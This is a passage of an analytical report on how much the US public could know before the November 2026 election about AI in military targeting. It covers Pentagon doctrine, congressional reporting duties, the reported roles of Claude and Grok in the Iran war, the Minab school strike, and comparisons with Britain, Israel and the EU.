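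The Pentagon has revised its doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack and so covers the software that the directive leaves out. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report from June 2026, describes the revision, which the Pentagon approved in April without telling the public. At present a human starts each action, but a new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For a weapon, that would mean moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. According to the chapter, US forces may also need "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of war and rivals' progress. The doctrine includes warnings against relying too heavily on AI and a call for ethical guidelines, but it does not include the guidelines.

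The targeting doctrine is not classified, but the newest public version is from 2018. During the war with Iran and after it, Americans could not read the current rules for choosing targets, although they could read the rule for weapons that their government has never said it has. This does not meet Thompson's condition that citizens can openly debate the rules for secret acts.

### What officials must report to Congress

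Congress has added three reporting duties to the directive, each through a yearly NDAA. Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act requires notice of any change to the directive within 30 days, with reasons. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons, and section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires notice of waivers.

These duties have much the same gaps as the directive. If a model recommended 1,000 targets in a day and officers approved all of them, the yearly report could still truthfully give the number of lethal autonomous weapons in use as zero. The 30-day notice covers only changes to the directive, not the targeting doctrine. The yearly reports go to committees, so citizens learn what is in them only if someone releases them.

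The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published a report on 14 October 2026, about three weeks before the election, on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The 10 included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. The department had issued six guidelines for responsible AI in 2021, but it did so in a memo, which does not bind staff as an instruction would. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed one official from each project. Six had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

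Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage. The GAO's staffing figures are firmer. By February, the office that helps to teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, or one person for every hundred projects, and the GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

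### Intelligence agencies and classified contracts

The directive applies only to the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA. President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, also covered the intelligence agencies. An accompanying public framework banned some uses, such as removing humans from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also required agencies to assess the risks of other sensitive uses and to list those uses every year.

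Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, confirms that the rescinded memorandum was Biden's. The replacement forbids unlawful surveillance, keeps commanders responsible and requires respect for constitutional rights. The privacy group EPIC calls this "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the change more narrowly, as removing "certain restrictions".

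A reader cannot fully settle that disagreement, because Trump's new memorandum orders a classified annex on sensitive issues. Biden's memorandum had one too. The new memorandum also asks for a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, but lets officials decide what those are. Civilian agencies must already publish a yearly list of their AI uses, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The new policy is supposed to resemble the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate", so officials could require some form of list from these agencies or leave them exempt.

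In one case, the memorandum specifies who must receive a report. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions for up to a year. They must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

The public knows more about who holds the classified contracts than about their terms. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that eight companies agreed in May to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, including Oracle, which was not among the seven announced on 1 May. Citizens can't learn from the companies' names which uses a supplier had ruled out, though the exact terms could show this.

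New rules on buying language models will add little to what the public knows about military AI. A White House budget office memo of December 2025 requires agencies to get information about a model from its vendor, which can include details of its filters and the hidden instructions that steer its answers. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that the memo does not bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the rules to them. Vendors give this information to the agency, not the public, so that the agency can check whether models are truthful and politically neutral. It would not show a Pentagon office how often a model mistakes civilian buildings for military ones.

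Officials also admit that the department classifies a lot of material incorrectly. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools for classifying and declassifying documents, because existing procedures lead to "incorrect classifications" and make useful data hard to access. An Air Force notice in August had described frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Feinberg was concerned with the military's own access to information, but the tools may also affect how much reaches the public. Tools trained on past decisions could repeat the same overclassification faster.

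### A reporting duty that disappeared

American officials have promised regular disclosure about a secret form of warfare before. On 1 July 2016 President Obama ordered the director of national intelligence to publish a yearly summary of US strikes, many of them by drones, outside areas of active hostilities, including estimates of combatant and non-combatant deaths. The first figures covered 2009 to 2015 and put non-combatant deaths at between 64 and 116 in 473 strikes. Outside organisations had counted several times as many such deaths, and now had an official estimate they could challenge.

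The Trump administration did not publish the summary due in May 2018. In March 2019, less than three years after the requirement began, Trump revoked the part of the order that contained it.

Congress had meanwhile passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report each year on civilian casualties from its own operations. Trump could not revoke a statute by order, so that duty survived, but it did not cover CIA strikes. Statutory rules on AI are likewise harder to remove than presidential ones. Biden's memorandum on AI lasted about nineteen months, whereas the NDAA's three reporting duties remain until they expire or Congress changes them. The Pentagon may still be able to weaken those duties by rewriting the definitions in its directive.

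### What officials said about the war with Iran

The US military confirmed that it had used "advanced AI tools" against Iran, Fox News reported. In spring 2026 Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was "not making lethal decisions", according to Mother Jones. His answer was about who gives final approval, which leaves open how much the software contributes before that point.

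Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was more specific in June, writing that xAI's model Grok had "enabled" US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. His statement was part of the administration's case that Elon Musk's data centres mattered to national security, so he had a reason to make Grok sound important. "Enabled" is also vague, because Grok might have suggested the targets, matched weapons to targets people had chosen, or just summarised reports.

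That month the Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human was always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. Some commanders were publicly cautious. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, telling a conference that troops had to be "very careful" about using AI in lethal operations.

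The best-known figure about Claude came from the press. The Washington Post reported that US forces used Claude to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first day of the war. RTVI repeats the claim, and *ברית מפתיעה* ("A surprising alliance"), from the Israeli news site ynet, gives a similar figure. Both were summarising the Post, so they don't independently confirm it. The figure covers targets identified rather than attacked, and it doesn't show how many of them people rejected.

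Military Times, as quoted in Mother Jones, reported that Claude ranked targets in Maven by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If so, a lawyer who relied on the draft would be checking the software's recommendation against the software's own argument for it. The lawyer could still reject the recommendation, but would have to notice what the draft left out.

The number of targets alone shows little about human scrutiny. Stanley's figures work out at one target roughly every three minutes:

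96 × 60 / 2,000 ≈ 2.9

But several officers can review targets at once. If 50 officers worked around the clock and each target needed one reviewer, each officer would have about 2 hours 24 minutes per target (50 × 2.88 minutes). With five officers, each would have about 14 minutes. Planners may also have examined many of the targets before the war. Hegseth's statement that humans make the decisions could be true in all these cases, so to judge the review, a citizen would need to know how many people reviewed the targets and what they checked.

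On 16 September Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told a congressional human rights hearing that AI had greatly sped up targeting. He cited Pentagon figures of more than 3,000 targets struck in the first week, and said the total had reached 13,000 by the ceasefire. The figures show how intense the bombing was, but determining how much AI sped it up would require a comparison with a similar campaign that didn't use AI, adjusted for the number of aircraft and missiles.

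While the Pentagon was assuring Americans that humans remained in charge, US diplomats were resisting an international text that would have required this. According to the Post's account, reported by RTVI, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours getting three requirements removed from the draft at UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which ended on 4 September: that the systems work predictably and reliably, that users take ethics into account, and that a human check targets chosen by AI before a strike. The session was closed to observers, and the UN had switched off its cameras. Neither government answered the Post's questions.

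These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a government can keep humans in charge today and still refuse to promise that it always will. But an American who heard only Hegseth's testimony would not have known that the government was making this distinction.

### The school in Minab

In February 2026 a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The school was next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Bloomberg gives an estimate of 120 children killed. Mother Jones reports that American Tomahawk missiles struck the school directly and killed more than 150 people, most of them young children.

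The Pentagon announced an investigation within weeks, but the announcement did not establish what had gone wrong. About seven months after the strike, UN experts called it a crime against humanity. Their opinion carries weight, but it is not a court ruling and does not show whether the attackers used AI to choose the school.

Much of the early American news coverage was about whether Claude had selected the school. Amodei said in June that he did not know whether it had played a part. Claude was used elsewhere in the war, but that does not show that it recommended this target. Hegseth's assurance about human decisions does not rule out that possibility, because a person could have approved Claude's recommendation.

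Alternatively, analysts may have relied on old information about the base without any help from AI, or software may have copied an error from a human database. Investigators could use the target file, the dates of the images and Maven's records of who saw and approved what to distinguish between these explanations. If a model misread an image, the military might need better tests or a different model, but if analysts used an old map, more automation might help. According to NDTV, some targeting experts have suggested automatically checking targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

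### Britain, Israel and the European Union

Britain has published a good deal about its rules for military AI. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as "appropriate" in the American directive. In November 2024 the ministry published more detailed instructions, Joint Service Publication 936, which require each main part of the ministry to have a senior officer responsible for AI.

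In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapons based largely on public evidence. The report asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. British citizens can therefore read a fuller debate between legislators and ministers than Americans could about the 2026 targeting doctrine. But these documents cover rules and risks and do not record what British forces have used in operations. The committee that oversees British intelligence cannot easily provide that information while an operation continues.

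Israel's army has said more about particular systems, partly because it wanted to advertise them. In November 2023 it publicly described Habsora ("the Gospel"), which uses AI to produce targets quickly. ynet reports that Habsora is a decision-support system the army uses to process intelligence and build target lists.

The Israeli army's Lavender system became public in April 2024, when the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. He cited six Israeli intelligence officers, some of whom said they had spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army replied that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

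The two accounts conflict most directly over how carefully analysts checked the results. A database that gives each person a score could fit both descriptions of the software. Feldstein repeated the figure of 37,000 to Congress in September 2026, but that did not confirm the officers' allegation. As with Minab, outsiders would need the system's records to know which account is right.

European Union law does little to fill such gaps. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates them. National security remains the responsibility of each member state. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must still publish a summary of the model's training material. Europeans could therefore learn something about how a company made a model, but the Act would not cover an army's use of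 a purely military version.

### What a voter could have known before November 2026

American officials were most open about what they planned to build. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the next steps for the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth wants in place by 1 October 2027. The president can create the command himself but must notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and senators could question the nominee in public at a confirmation hearing. On 1 October the army issued plans to speed up fielding of "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles by fiscal 2028.

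All the information in the table was available before the 3 November election, though a voter might have had to read specialist or foreign news to find some of it.

| What a voter could have known | How it became public | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons normally need senior review, which the deputy secretary can waive | Official directive, January 2023 | What the new version would change |
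| Trump had replaced Biden's rules on AI in national security | Official memorandum, June 2026 | What the classified annex would allow |
| New targeting doctrine foresaw AI starting actions while humans watched | Bloomberg, June 2026 | The full text |
| Hegseth said humans, not AI, made lethal decisions | Senate testimony, spring 2026 | How closely people checked targets |
| A Pentagon official credited Grok with enabling strikes on 2,000 targets | Official statement, June 2026 | What Grok did |
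| Claude reportedly helped find almost 1,000 targets in one day | Washington Post | How many were wrong, and how many people rejected |
| A strike on a school in Minab killed many children, and the Pentagon was investigating | Press reports and an official announcement, spring 2026 | Whether AI played a part |
| US diplomats reportedly helped remove a human check on targets from a UN draft | Washington Post, September 2026 | Their reasons |
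| Hegseth wanted an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 | Official memo, September 2026 | Which decisions its weapons would make alone |
| Some Pentagon AI projects did not follow the department's guidelines | GAO report, October 2026 | How common this was among the other projects |
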